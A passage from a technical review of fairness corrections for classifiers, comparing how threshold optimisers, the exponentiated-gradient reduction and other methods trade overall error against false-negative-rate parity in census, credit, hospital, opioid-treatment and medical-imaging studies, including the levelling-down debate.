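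The correction widened the precision gap between groups, as the identity linking precision to error rates would suggest. On the income task, the gap rose from 23 points to 31 under FNR parity and to 33 under equalised odds. Jiang and Dobriban's own method also limits the precision gap, along with the demographic parity gap and both error-rate gaps. Meeting all four conditions raised the overall error by 7 points on COMPAS and 10 on the income task. A rule that they tuned on the test data raised it by almost as much, so most of the increase comes from combining the conditions rather than from a poor algorithm. A reported loss of accuracy from "fairness" is hard to interpret without knowing how many conditions were imposed.

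### Does correction after training lose much accuracy?

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, state that post-processing methods often reduce accuracy significantly. Their experiments concern demographic parity, and they leave equalised odds to future work, so their statement may not contradict Cruz and Hardt. The choice of fairness criterion can make a large difference. In the credit-score study, demographic parity cost the lender 30.2% of the maximum profit, over four times as much as FNR parity.

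Their own results only partly support the statement. They compared a post-processing method, FairBayes, with two methods that act during training, EPO and FairBiNN, on two tabular datasets and two face-image datasets. They scored each method by the area its trade-off curve covers, where larger is better, and by a second area that grows when some settings give poor results, where smaller is better.

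| Dataset | FairBayes: covered / poor | EPO: covered / poor | FairBiNN: covered / poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.785 / 0.253 | 0.724 / 0.480 | 0.755 / 0.351 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 / 0.172 | 0.819 / 0.221 | 0.841 / 0.216 |
| CelebA (images) | 0.726 / 0.262 | 0.773 / 0.456 | 0.692 / 0.383 |
| UTKFace (images) | 0.820 / 0.156 | 0.846 / 0.444 | 0.888 / 0.258 |

FairBayes had higher coverage than both comparison methods on Adult, higher coverage than one of them on CelebA, and lower coverage than both on COMPAS and the remaining dataset. The differences on COMPAS are no larger than the standard deviation of FairBayes's coverage over five runs. FairBayes had the fewest poor results on all four datasets.

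Sakata and Fukuchi's method trains the model to produce features that suit the later correction, then applies the same group thresholds as FairBayes. It covered more than FairBayes on every dataset, with a small gain on Adult (0.801 against 0.785) and the largest on CelebA (0.820 against 0.726). The CelebA result is a reason for caution about extending Cruz and Hardt's conclusion to images, which they did not test. An ordinary model may be nearly as good a starting point as any for a large table but not for photographs.

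### The reduction on twelve older tasks

In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested the exponentiated-gradient reduction, with XGBoost as the base learner, on 12 tasks drawn from Adult, COMPAS, the law school data, German credit records, hospital records of diabetes patients and CelebA. The sensitive attribute was sex, race or age. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

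Under FNR parity, the best setting reduced the average FNR gap only from 8.5 points to 7.0 and raised the overall error from 22.0% to 22.3%. Under equalised odds, the larger of the two error-rate gaps fell from 9.9 points to 8.3, and the overall error rose to 22.2%. Both the increases in error and the reductions in the gaps are small, but these are averages over 12 tasks, and the effects on some tasks could be large.

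Changing the tolerance, which was supposed to control the allowed gap, made almost no difference. The FNR gap under FNR parity stayed between 7.0 and 8.0 points for tolerances from 0.01 to 0.9, even though a tolerance of 0.9 would permit almost any gap. One possible explanation is the confusion over Fairlearn's eps setting. If Kenfack and colleagues varied eps, they changed the cap on the multipliers and left the slack at its default. Overfitting is another possibility.

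Kenfack and colleagues also report that the reduction lowered the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.803 to about 0.70 at every tolerance. AUC measures ranking quality as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. They attribute the drop to the reduction's randomised mix of models, which doesn't produce calibrated scores.

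Much of that drop probably comes from ties rather than from enforcing parity, because a mix of yes-or-no classifiers gives most people a value of exactly 0 or 1. In the running example, replacing the original four-valued score with the uncorrected classifier's labels lowers the AUC from 0.838 to 0.763, even with no fairness constraint. The loss doesn't imply that the decisions became less accurate, but it matters if someone needs to rank patients or applicants by risk. In that case, a designer should keep the original model's scores.

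The study proposes FairTFM, a model trained once on synthetic tables that can then be applied to a new table without retraining. One version narrowed the average FNR gap more than the reduction did, to 5.6 points, and kept a higher AUC, 0.803. But its overall error was 24.8%, 2.8 points above that of plain XGBoost. It added about one point of error for each point of gap closed, compared with about 0.2 for the reduction.

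In a separate experiment on the survey's income task in Alabama, Kenfack and colleagues compared sex, race and age. The gaps were larger for race than for the other two attributes with every method. The reduction offered better trade-offs than FairTFM for age under both FNR parity and equalised odds, while FairTFM matched or beat it for sex. Race was limited to Black and white people, and age was split at 25, so other groupings could change the order.

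Boubekraoui and colleagues report that their generalised version of the exponentiated-gradient reduction improved fairness without making predictions less effective. Seven of their ten datasets have more than two classes, so most of their evidence does not concern equalising misses in yes-or-no decisions.

### The costs side by side

The table gives accuracy results as overall error. For studies that plot their results, it describes the direction or size of the effect in words.

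| Data and study | Sensitive attribute | Method and constraint | Gap between groups | Effect on overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, 2003 | Race, four groups | Thresholds, exact FNR parity | Closed | Profit 7.2% below maximum |
| Credit scores, 2003 | Race, four groups | Thresholds, exact equalised odds | Closed | Profit 19.8% below maximum |
| Adult, Agarwal and colleagues | Sex; sex and race | Both methods, equalised odds | Greatly reduced | Small rise |
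| COMPAS and law school, Agarwal and colleagues | Race, two groups | Both methods, equalised odds | Greatly reduced | Small rise |
| Dutch census, Agarwal and colleagues | Sex | Both methods, equalised odds | Greatly reduced | Largest relative rise of the four datasets |
| Survey income task, Cruz and Hardt | Race, four groups | Thresholds, equalised odds | 38 points before correction | No rival had a lower error at the same gap |
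| Survey income task, Cruz and Hardt | Race, two groups | Thresholds, equalised odds | 16 points before correction | No rival had a lower error at the same gap |
| COMPAS, Jiang and Dobriban | Two groups | Post-processing, equalised odds | FNR 27 to 9 points; FPR 19 to 4 | 32% to 33% |
| Survey income task, Jiang and Dobriban | Five groups | Post-processing, equalised odds | FNR 24 to 6 points; FPR 9 to 6 | 21% to 22% |
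| Survey income task, Jiang and Dobriban | Five groups | Post-processing, FNR parity | FNR 25 to 11 points | 22% to 21% |
| Twelve tasks, Kenfack and colleagues | Sex, race or age | Reduction, FNR parity | FNR 8.5 to 7.0 points | 22.0% to 22.3% |
| Twelve tasks, Kenfack and colleagues | Sex, race or age | Reduction, equalised odds | Larger gap 9.9 to 8.3 points | 22.0% to 22.2% |

The studies differ less on how much overall error rises than on which method is best. In every row of the table that gives an overall error rate, narrowing the error-rate gaps between groups raised it by about one percentage point or less. However, some gap remains in all of those results, and closing the last of it can add the most error, especially under equalised odds.

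The 2018 experiments slightly favour the reduction, while Cruz and Hardt's study of 11,000 models favours thresholds. Cruz and Hardt's evidence is stronger because they compared the methods at the same remaining gap between groups and on much larger test sets. The other recent experiments don't settle which method is better, because Sakata and Fukuchi imposed a different condition, and Kenfack and colleagues tested the reduction against their own model but not against group thresholds.

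The table has few entries for FNR parity alone. Most researchers impose equalised odds, which also equalises false-positive rates, so their results may overstate the increase in overall error for a designer who needs only FNR parity. Sex and age appear less often than race, and the differences between Alabama's three attributes suggest that a result for one attribute is a poor guide to another.

### What the datasets record

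Much of the data is old. The German credit records date from 1973 to 1975, the law school data from 1991, the Dutch census from 2001 and the diabetes records from 1999 to 2008. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because other researchers had found biased measurements and features that leak the outcome. They also left out the German records, which cover only 1,000 people and are encoded so that a person's sex can't be recovered. Both datasets are among Kenfack and colleagues' 12 tasks, and COMPAS appears in most of the other comparisons.

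The American Community Survey is newer and much larger, but its tasks are exercises built from census answers. The commuting task is to predict whether a journey to work takes more than 20 minutes, a cut-off close to the median. Missing a long commute harms no one, so the survey can show how error rates respond to a constraint but not whether a given exchange of misses for false alarms is worthwhile. The base rates are also far from those of many medical tasks, where positives are rare and FNR parity may therefore add less error.

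### Programmes with a fixed number of places

Some of the most favourable results come from public policy. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2021) covers programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, each of which could help only a limited number of people. Adjusting the selection after training made it substantially fairer with a negligible loss of accuracy.

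The task differs from ordinary classification because the number of positive labels is fixed. A model ranks people by need, and the programme takes those at the top of the list. To reduce misses in one group, a designer must therefore give its members places that would otherwise go to people in another group. The natural measure of accuracy also changes to precision, the share of places that go to people who need them.

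In the running example, such exchanges do not lower precision when the people exchanged have the same score. Suppose a programme fills its 100 places from the people who score 0.9, of whom 400 are in A and 100 in B. Choosing among them at random would give about 80 places to A and 20 to B, and would reach 12.4% of A's true cases but only 4.9% of B's. Giving 61 places to A and 39 to B would reach 9.5% of the true cases in each group. Precision is 90% under both allocations.

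| Places | Precision, highest scores first | Precision, equal true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 257 | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 90% | 83% |
| 900 | 77% | 74% |

Parity doesn't raise the overall error rate until there are about 257 places, when B runs out of people who score 0.9. With 500 places, the programme has to pass over about 119 people in A who score 0.9 and take people in B who score 0.6, so it reaches about 36 fewer true cases. With 900 places, parity raises the overall error rate by about 2.5 points, nearly the same increase as under the threshold optimiser.

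A fixed number of places therefore doesn't by itself ensure that parity adds little error. Parity adds little error when each group has enough people with similar levels of need near the top of the list. Rodolfa and colleagues found that their result held for different numbers of places, which suggests that the groups in their data overlapped more at the top than A and B do. A hospital that screens every patient has no fixed number of places to fill, and its overall error includes every false alarm it adds to find more cases.

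## Studies on patient records

### Hospital stays in Wales

Abakasanga and colleagues applied both methods to 62,243 hospital admissions of 9,618 adults with learning disabilities in Wales. Their models use data from the first 24 hours of an admission to predict whether the patient will stay for at least four days. A hospital that relied on the prediction could discharge a patient too early if the model failed to predict a long stay.

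The base model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained one for men and one for women, each on equal numbers of long and short stays. Balancing the data favours balanced accuracy over overall accuracy, so even the uncorrected models produce many false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Each range in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest rates among the ethnic groups.

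| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Overall FNR, uncorrected | 22.4% | 22.9% |
| Overall FPR, uncorrected | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, uncorrected | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| FNR range, uncorrected | 13.8 points | 12 points |
| FNR range, threshold optimiser | 15.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Balanced accuracy range, uncorrected | 9.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Balanced accuracy range, threshold optimiser | 7.7 points | 16.7 points |
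| Change in FPR range, threshold optimiser | 7.4 points narrower | 9.8 points wider |

The threshold optimiser, which was supposed to equalise FNR, narrowed the FNR range for women but widened their ranges in FPR and balanced accuracy. For men, it widened the FNR range and narrowed the other two. The exponentiated-gradient reduction narrowed the men's FNR range by 9 points, to about 4.8, but did not even out the FPR or balanced accuracy for either sex.

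Abakasanga and colleagues conclude that the threshold optimiser evened out performance more and that overall accuracy remained strong. But the main text reports only how the ranges changed after correction, not the overall FNR, FPR or balanced accuracy, so the article is weak evidence on how much either method raises the overall error rate.

Even the changes in the ranges may be mostly chance. White patients account for about 80% of admissions, and Black, Asian, Mixed and Other patients for less than 3% each. Among women, the Other group has the lowest FNR, at 11.1%, but accounts for only 0.19% of admissions, or about 57. About half of those were in the test data, and some 30% of the group's admissions were long stays, so the FNR is based on about nine long stays. An FNR of 11.1% is one miss in nine. A second miss would have doubled it to 22.2%, close to the rate for all women, and that change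 is larger than the optimiser's 3.6-point improvement.

Another reason to doubt the reduction's result for men is that the constraint may never have taken effect. It allowed an FNR range of up to 20 points, and the uncorrected model's range on the test data was only 13.8. If the range on the training data was similar, the model met the constraint from the start and nothing would have raised the multipliers. Random differences between two training runs could then explain the change, since a few admissions can move a small group's FNR by several points.

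### Treatment for opioid use disorder

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, using records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes in the United States that ended between 2015 and 2019. All the patients were due to receive methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone, the standard medications for opioid use disorder.

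The study has two prediction tasks. In the dropout task, the positive cases are the 54% of episodes in which the patient stopped attending. In the retention task, they are the 39% in which the patient stayed in treatment for more than 180 days. Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network for each task, and averaged the results over ten runs. Besides the threshold optimiser and the reduction, they tested reweighing, which gives each training example a fixed weight so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data.

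Wang and colleagues' most accurate model used boosted trees. Before correction, it missed 44.4% of the white patients and 21.4% of the Black patients who dropped out. Among patients who did not drop out, it wrongly flagged 30.1% of white patients and 56.9% of Black patients. The table gives the results for this model. In each cell, the first figure is the larger of the gaps in false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR), in percentage points, and the second is the overall error rate.

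| Task and attribute | Uncorrected | Reweighing | Reduction | Threshold optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, race | 26.8 / 37.4% | 3.2 / 37.5% | 4.5 / 36.6% | 1.4 / 37.6% |
| Dropout, ethnicity | 17.1 / 37.4% | 3.3 / 37.5% | 4.5 / 36.5% | 0.9 / 37.2% |
| Dropout, age | 14.5 / 37.4% | 4.6 / 37.4% | 4.6 / 36.5% | 1.2 / 37.4% |
| Retention, race | 23.5 / 34.1% | 7.9 / 34.2% | 0.8 / 34.3% | 0.9 / 37.4% |
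| Retention, ethnicity | 11.0 / 34.1% | 0.8 / 34.2% | 1.2 / 34.1% | 1.1 / 37.2% |
| Retention, age | 45.0 / 34.1% | 4.5 / 34.6% | 2.7 / 34.6% | 1.7 / 38.6% |

All three methods closed most of each gap. In the dropout task, they changed the overall error by less than one percentage point. The exponentiated-gradient reduction lowered it, mainly by flagging many more white patients, whose FNR fell from 44.4% to 25.1% while their FPR rose from 30.1% to 49.9%. More than half of all patients drop out, so flagging more people can reduce total errors. A lower threshold for everyone would probably have reduced the error too, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to parity.

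In the retention task, the threshold optimiser raised the error by 3.0 to 4.4 points, while the reduction raised it by at most 0.5 points. This difference is probably weaker evidence against group thresholds than it appears, because the results for logistic regression suggest that the optimiser wasn't minimising overall error. A classifier that predicts that nobody will stay satisfies equalised odds and is wrong 38.7% of the time, so an optimiser that minimised error under equalised odds would have done at least as well. The logistic regression's error after correction was 39.1% for race, 40.4% for ethnicity and 43.0% for age.

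The optimiser may have been maximising balanced accuracy, one of the objectives Fairlearn offers. When it corrected the logistic regression for race, balanced accuracy rose from 56.9% to 60.8% for white patients and from 60.5% to 60.8% for Black patients, but overall error also rose by 3.5 points. Most of the added error in the retention task therefore probably comes from the choice of objective rather than from parity.

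Wang and colleagues also warn that a method can close a gap while making an error rate worse in every group. In the correction for race just described, the FPR rose from 11.1% to 38.9% for white patients and from 24.6% to 39.3% for Black patients. Misses fell in both groups, however, so this was an exchange of one error for another. In the dropout task, the optimiser made the opposite exchange when it corrected the logistic regression for age:

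| Age | FNR before | FNR after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 38.1% | 44.5% | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| 25–54 | 40.3% | 44.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| 55 and over | 25.9% | 44.6% | 49.3% | 36.3% |

The gap in false negative rates between the three age groups almost disappeared, but the model missed more of the patients about to drop out in every group, and overall error rose by 1.5 percentage points. If a clinic used the model to decide whom to call or offer counselling, fewer of these patients would get help in each age group.

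The threshold optimiser mostly failed on the neural network. The racial gap fell from 28.3 to 20.1 points in the dropout task but rose from 21.2 to 22.6 points in the retention task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for a change of threshold to have much effect. That explanation seems incomplete, because a threshold optimiser can equalise error rates by randomising even when a score has only two values. With groups this large, an error in the set-up is at least as likely.

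### Remote mental-health assessments

Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, studied classifiers designed to detect mental health conditions from facial expressions, voice, language and heart rate in recorded video interviews. Their sample had only 73 people, 51 of whom had a mental health condition. The researchers used Fairlearn to set group thresholds under equalised odds, separately for race, gender, age and education.

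Error rates became more equal for all four attributes, even when the correction targeted only one of them. The correction also lowered F1 by 0.06 on average. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate, and Jiang and colleagues averaged it over the positive and negative classes. A change in F1 doesn't translate directly into a change in error rate, but in the running example, exact equalised odds lowers the same average from 0.76 to 0.72 and raises the overall error by 4.1 points.

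The drop in F1 is statistically significant over 100 rounds of cross-validation, but every round draws on the same participants. Only 22 of them had no mental health condition, and each round used about 18 of those 22 to set the thresholds. Split across three racial groups, that is about six people per group, so one person can change a group's FPR by about 17 points. Thresholds based on so few people will fit new cases poorly, which could explain much of the drop in F1. In a preliminary test, Jiang and colleagues found the exponentiated-gradient reduction less effective than group thresholds, but they did not pursue the comparison.

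### A single threshold chosen for fairness

*Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, by Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan (2024), reports a much larger loss of accuracy, but it tests a different kind of threshold rule. The data come from a 2020 national survey of 32,893 Americans, 207 of whom had opioid use disorder, not from medical records.

Yaseliani and colleagues choose one threshold for each attribute and apply it to everybody, rather than setting a separate threshold for each group. For sex, they choose the threshold at which recall (the true-positive rate) and specificity (one minus the FPR) differ least between men and women. They consider only thresholds with a recall of at least 70% and an accuracy of at least 50%. The rule can be applied without knowing a patient's sex, but any change to the threshold affects the error rates of both men and women. The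 rates often become similar only when the threshold is so low that the model detects most cases in both groups and produces many false alarms.

In one neural network, adjusting the threshold for sex lowered it from 50% to 18.4%. Recall rose from 7.1% to 85.7% for men and from 29.6% to 85.2% for women. Specificity fell from over 99% to about 59% in both groups, and the overall error rose from 1% to about 41%. The network detected 26 more of the 41 people with the disorder in the test data, with about 100 more false alarms for each additional person detected.

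FNR parity required almost none of this increase in error. The FNR gap is 22.5 points and women with the disorder make up 0.4% of the test data, so by the limit given earlier, parity could have added at most about 0.1 points. The rest of the increase comes from using a single threshold, also requiring similar specificity, and setting a minimum recall of 70%, which the original network was far from meeting.

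A second network initially detected 29 of the 41 cases, a recall of 70.7%. Yaseliani and colleagues combined its thresholds for sex, race, income, marital status and working hours in a weighted vote. This raised the number of cases detected to 38, but the overall error rose from 2.8% to 9.8%, with about 50 more false alarms for each additional case. The results for separate groups are less reliable. Recall among Black respondents rose from 33% to 100% at the threshold chosen for race, but the test data contain only about three Black respondents with the disorder.

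### How a shared threshold creates a gap in medical images

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, examined how differences in error rates arise when a model applies the same threshold to everyone. They tested 133 models on ten public collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. They set each model's threshold to find 80% of the positive images in the validation data.

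As with groups A and B, a shared threshold correctly flags more of the sick patients in a group with higher scores and wrongly flags more of its healthy ones. This can happen even if the AUC is the same in every group.

The chest X-rays mostly fit this description. Two of the hospitals recorded race, and the researchers tested 117 models in each. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC in either hospital, but the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models in one hospital and 54 in the other. The typical gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates was 12 percentage points in the first hospital and 6 in the second, compared with the 3 to 4 expected by chance.

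The evidence for a gap in sensitivity, the medical term for the true-positive rate, is weaker. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial difference in sensitivity within either hospital, but 70 models had a significant difference when they combined the hospitals. Differences between the hospitals may explain part of that gap. A real gap within a hospital could also have gone undetected, because sensitivity depends only on the images that show the disease, which are usually a minority. Groups with the lowest FPR did tend to have the lowest sensitivity, as expected if the explanation based on higher scores is correct.

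Lotfinia and colleagues sensibly recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test a correction. A correction can raise overall error even when the groups' AUCs are similar. In the running example, the AUC is 0.845 in A and 0.802 in B, while the FNRs differ by 26 points. Closing the FNR gap with group thresholds adds 2.4 points to the overall error, because the scores are calibrated.

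In earlier work cited by Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views rather than for racial groups. A hospital could do this without recording anyone's race, which would avoid some of the legal problems of group thresholds.

### Race, ethnicity, age and sex

The gaps in these studies are usually largest for race and age and smallest for sex. In the opioid-treatment data, boosted trees had a 45-point gap between age groups in the retention task, while no model's gap between men and women reached 3 points. Wang and colleagues therefore report no correction for sex.

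In the retention task, correcting larger gaps between groups added more error. Applying the reduction to the boosted trees raised the overall error by 0.5 percentage points for age, 0.2 for race and almost nothing for ethnicity. These increases are small partly because the groups that changed most are small. Under the age correction, the false negative rate for patients aged 55 and over rose from 32.8% to 68.8%, while their false positive rate fell from 44.1% to 15.4%. About half of these patients stayed in treatment, so the two rates count about equally, and the group's error rate rose from about 38% to 42%. The group accounts for a tenth of all episodes, so this adds about 0.4 percentage points to the overall error.

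Differences between age groups may also be harder to correct with thresholds alone. Lotfinia and colleagues found that, within hospitals, AUC differed significantly by age for 64 of the 117 chest X-ray models but never differed significantly by race. Such differences matter most under equalised odds, which limits every group to the lowest ROC curve.

Withholding the attribute from the model had opposite effects for race and age. When Wang and colleagues removed race from the boosted trees' inputs in the dropout task, the FPR gap between Black and white patients fell from 26.8 to 15.6 points. When they removed age instead, the gap between age groups grew from 9.6 to 18.2 points. The AUC hardly changed in either case.

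The gaps also change over time. Between the older treatment records and those from 2020 to 2023, the racial gap for boosted trees fell from 26.8 to 15.4 points in the dropout task and from 23.5 to 12.9 points in the retention task. The age gap in the retention task stayed at about 46 points. A correction designed for the older records might therefore be too strong for race and about right for age.

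### What past records leave out

No patient in any of these studies received different care because of a corrected prediction. The researchers compared predictions with known outcomes, so they could count additional false alarms but not measure the harm these would do. In an opioid clinic, a false alarm might mean an unnecessary phone call, or it might take a counsellor's time away from someone about to drop out. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If a phone call persuades a patient to stay, the records will show a false alarm even though the prediction was useful.

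The labels also depend on past care. In the Welsh data, a positive case is someone who stayed in hospital for at least four days, whether or not they needed to. Abakasanga and colleagues cite research that attributes very long stays partly to failings in the system that supports people with learning disabilities. Black patients had the highest rate of long stays, 52% of admissions for men and 66% for women. If some of those stays were due to delays in arranging care at home, a model with equal false-negative rates would predict those delays equally well for each group.

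In the opioid-treatment data, the dropout label depends on the reason the clinic recorded for the end of treatment. Patients count as negatives if the clinic expelled them for breaking its rules, or if they went to prison or died. Wang and colleagues chose this definition because outreach is less likely to prevent such endings. But if clinics expel patients more readily in one group, that group will have fewer recorded dropouts, and equal error rates won't show this difference.

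## Group-by-group evidence on who gains and who loses

A gap in false-negative rates narrows when a model misses fewer true cases in the group with the higher rate or more in the group with the lower rate. The size of the gap and the overall error rate are not enough to tell which happened. In the opioid-treatment data, for example, the threshold optimiser almost closed the gap between age groups but missed more patients in every group.

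### One gap, three ways to close it

In the running example, many rules achieve exact FNR parity with almost the same overall error. The table below shows three of them. The last column is the total loss if a false positive counts as much as 1.2 false negatives, which might be reasonable if every positive label leads to an expensive test.

| Rule | FNR in A | FNR in B | Missed cases | False positives | Overall error rate | Loss at 1.2 |
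|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 17.2% | 43.2% | 260 | 210 | 23.5% | 512 |
| Parity at A's original rate | 17.2% | 17.2% | 164 | 354 | 25.9% | 589 |
| Parity at the average rate | 27.4% | 27.4% | 260 | 259 | 25.9% | 571 |
| Parity close to B's original rate | 37.9% | 37.9% | 360 | 159 | 26.0% | 552 |

When false positives and false negatives carry equal penalties, the optimiser leaves decisions in group A unchanged and finds 96 more true cases in group B. Raising the false-positive penalty to 1.2 times the false-negative penalty moves the best threshold without a parity constraint from 0.5 to about 0.55, which changes nobody's label. But it reverses the ranking of the three parity rules. The rule with the lowest total penalty now raises A's FNR from 17.2% to 37.9% and lowers B's only from 43.2% to 37.9%. It rejects everyone in A who scores 0.6, so it misses 120 more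 true cases there and finds about 20 more in B, a net increase of about 100 missed cases over the uncorrected rule. The optimiser switches to this rule once the false-positive penalty is about 1% higher than the false-negative penalty.

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. In this example, making A worse off doesn't help B, because each group has its own threshold. If the designer kept B's new rule and gave A back its old one, the classifier would find 120 more true cases and also produce 80 more false positives. The loss would fall from 552 to 528, but the FNR gap would reopen to 20.7 points. When a programme has a fixed number of places, however, B can gain places only if A gives some up.

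### The levelling-down objection

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that levelling down is common and rarely justified. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses it more often in Black patients than in white patients. The hospital could first change the label to high-risk for the Black patients about whom the model is least certain. This would find more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, further relabelling would add more false alarms than the hospital could accept. The hospital could then close the rest of the gap only by relabelling some white patients as low-risk, which would leave cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

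Standard methods tend to raise one group's rate and lower the other's because parity requires the rates to match but doesn't set their level, and designers usually choose the level that gives the highest accuracy. Changing labels near the threshold reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate solution is often a small change to both rates. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's exponentiated-gradient reduction on the Adult income data under false-negative-rate parity, the true-positive rate rose for women and fell for men. Fairness reports usually give only the difference between the groups, so their readers would not see the fall for men.

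In medicine, a correct prediction is valuable in itself, so lowering a group's rate of correct predictions harms people. Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that deliberately worsening a group's results shows a lack of equal concern, can stigmatise people, and wastes an opportunity to help the disadvantaged. Most theories of distributive justice give little support to a loss that benefits nobody. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, so neither has a reason to favour such a loss. Only someone who values equality for its own sake does, and even that person might think the harm too great.

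This is a strong case against the final step in the cancer example, but a weaker one against parity in general, because the worse-served group usually gains something. How much each group gains or loses has to be measured.

### Gains and losses in 44 tasks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, built from five tabular datasets and four types of model. Of these tasks, 32 had one sensitive attribute (sex, race or age). A positive label meant the favourable outcome, such as good credit. The researchers ran each method 20 times per task and counted a change only if it was statistically significant. They use "privileged" for the group that traditionally gets more favourable outcomes.

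The table shows changes in the true-positive rate for four of the methods. Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that its predictions reveal less about a person's group, and FairSMOTE balances the training data with synthetic examples.

| Method | Privileged group: tasks with a rise / fall | Unprivileged group: tasks with a rise / fall | Mean change, privileged | Mean change, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
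| Equalised-odds post-processing | 1 / 19 | 14 / 3 | −4.3 points | +2.5 points |
| Reweighing | 0 / 20 | 18 / 0 | −5.8 points | +5.5 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 4 / 17 | 16 / 4 | −4.9 points | +4.3 points |
| FairSMOTE | 9 / 21 | 21 / 0 | −3.5 points | +8.1 points |

Across all eight methods (256 combinations of method and task), the privileged group's true-positive rate fell in 130 cases and rose in 19, while the unprivileged group's rose in 142 and fell in 11. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, which fits the direction of the changes better than their size. With FairSMOTE, the unprivileged group's average gain was more than twice the privileged group's loss.

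Equalised-odds post-processing, the method closest to a threshold optimiser, had a less favourable result. More than three-fifths of the average narrowing of the gap between groups came from the privileged group's losses. The unprivileged group's false-positive rate also rose by 5.7 points, more than twice the rise in its true-positive rate. The study did not include the exponentiated-gradient reduction.

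In the other 12 tasks, two attributes such as sex and race together defined four groups. Seven of the methods could handle these tasks, giving 84 cases. The most favoured group's true-positive rate fell in 39 cases and rose in 16, while the least favoured group's rate rose in 43 and fell in 4.

Earlier studies of images and text found worse results. Zietlow and colleagues reported that most fairness methods for images lowered the average true-positive rate in every group. Maheshwari and colleagues studied both kinds of data with several sensitive attributes and found that the methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. A likely reason is that large image models memorise their training labels, so a parity constraint has nothing to correct in training and its effect on new cases is largely accidental. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average training error was 9%,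 and the groups' rates moved in the same directions on training and test data. This supports the explanation, although they did not test it by varying model size.

Another experiment applied MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group. MirrorFair combines predictions from a model trained on the real data with those from a model trained on data with altered group labels. Compared with applying it to everyone, this one-sided correction gave the privileged group a higher true-positive rate in 16 of the 32 single-attribute tasks and a lower one in only one. The unprivileged group's results hardly changed. Overall accuracy was better in two tasks, worse in two and statistically indistinguishable in the rest. The true-positive gap between groups was wider in seven tasks and narrower in two. About one more person in every hundred received the favourable label. The privileged group's losses under the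 two-sided version therefore brought some extra equality but almost no gain in accuracy. A one-sided correction needs the group label for each decision, so it raises the same legal questions as group thresholds.

### Race and sex combined

A method can narrow the gap between men and women and the gap between racial groups, yet serve a combined group such as Black women worse. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) looked for such losses in four prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. Tomar combined race and sex into up to 18 groups and kept those with at least 25 people in the test data. The threshold optimiser was constrained to equalised odds, mostly with logistic regression as the base model.

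| | Loss in the whole population | Loss in the worst-off combined group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.3 points | 13.3 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 5.7 points | 3.2 points |

The two rows differ so much because the optimiser maximised balanced accuracy, while the uncorrected models used their ordinary threshold. Suppose 10% of people are positive. A model that labels everyone negative has an accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. One with a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30% scores 70% on both measures. Moving from the first model to the second lowers accuracy by 20 points and raises balanced accuracy by 20. Much of the 13.3-point loss is a shift of this kind rather than an effect of equalising error rates.

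Some real loss remains, since a fall of 5.7 points in balanced accuracy means the FNR and FPR together rose by 11.4 points. However, Tomar's averages include runs in which the optimiser lacked some or all of the group labels, so parity may not account for the whole rise either.

The optimiser narrowed the largest error-rate gap between combined groups by 8.7 points on average. But in 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, either a gap between combined groups widened or the worst-off combined group lost accuracy. As a baseline, retraining the uncorrected model with a different random seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. With balanced accuracy in place of accuracy, the difference is smaller but still substantial (74.6% against 50.2%).

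Tomar found no sign that one combined group bore most of the loss. The hardest-hit group lost 5.6 points more balanced accuracy than the population, but two uncorrected runs with different seeds typically differed by 6.2 points on the same measure. Tomar concludes that the optimiser levels down, since equalised odds holds every group to the lowest ROC curve. That is plausible, but balanced accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so some groups may have had fewer missed cases and many more false alarms.

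### Extreme cases that averages hide

Group averages can also improve while the model treats some individuals in a way that depends more on their group. Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025, *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*) changed only a person's recorded group and measured how far the model's output moved. They then used extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to estimate the largest disadvantage to expect over a given number of cases.

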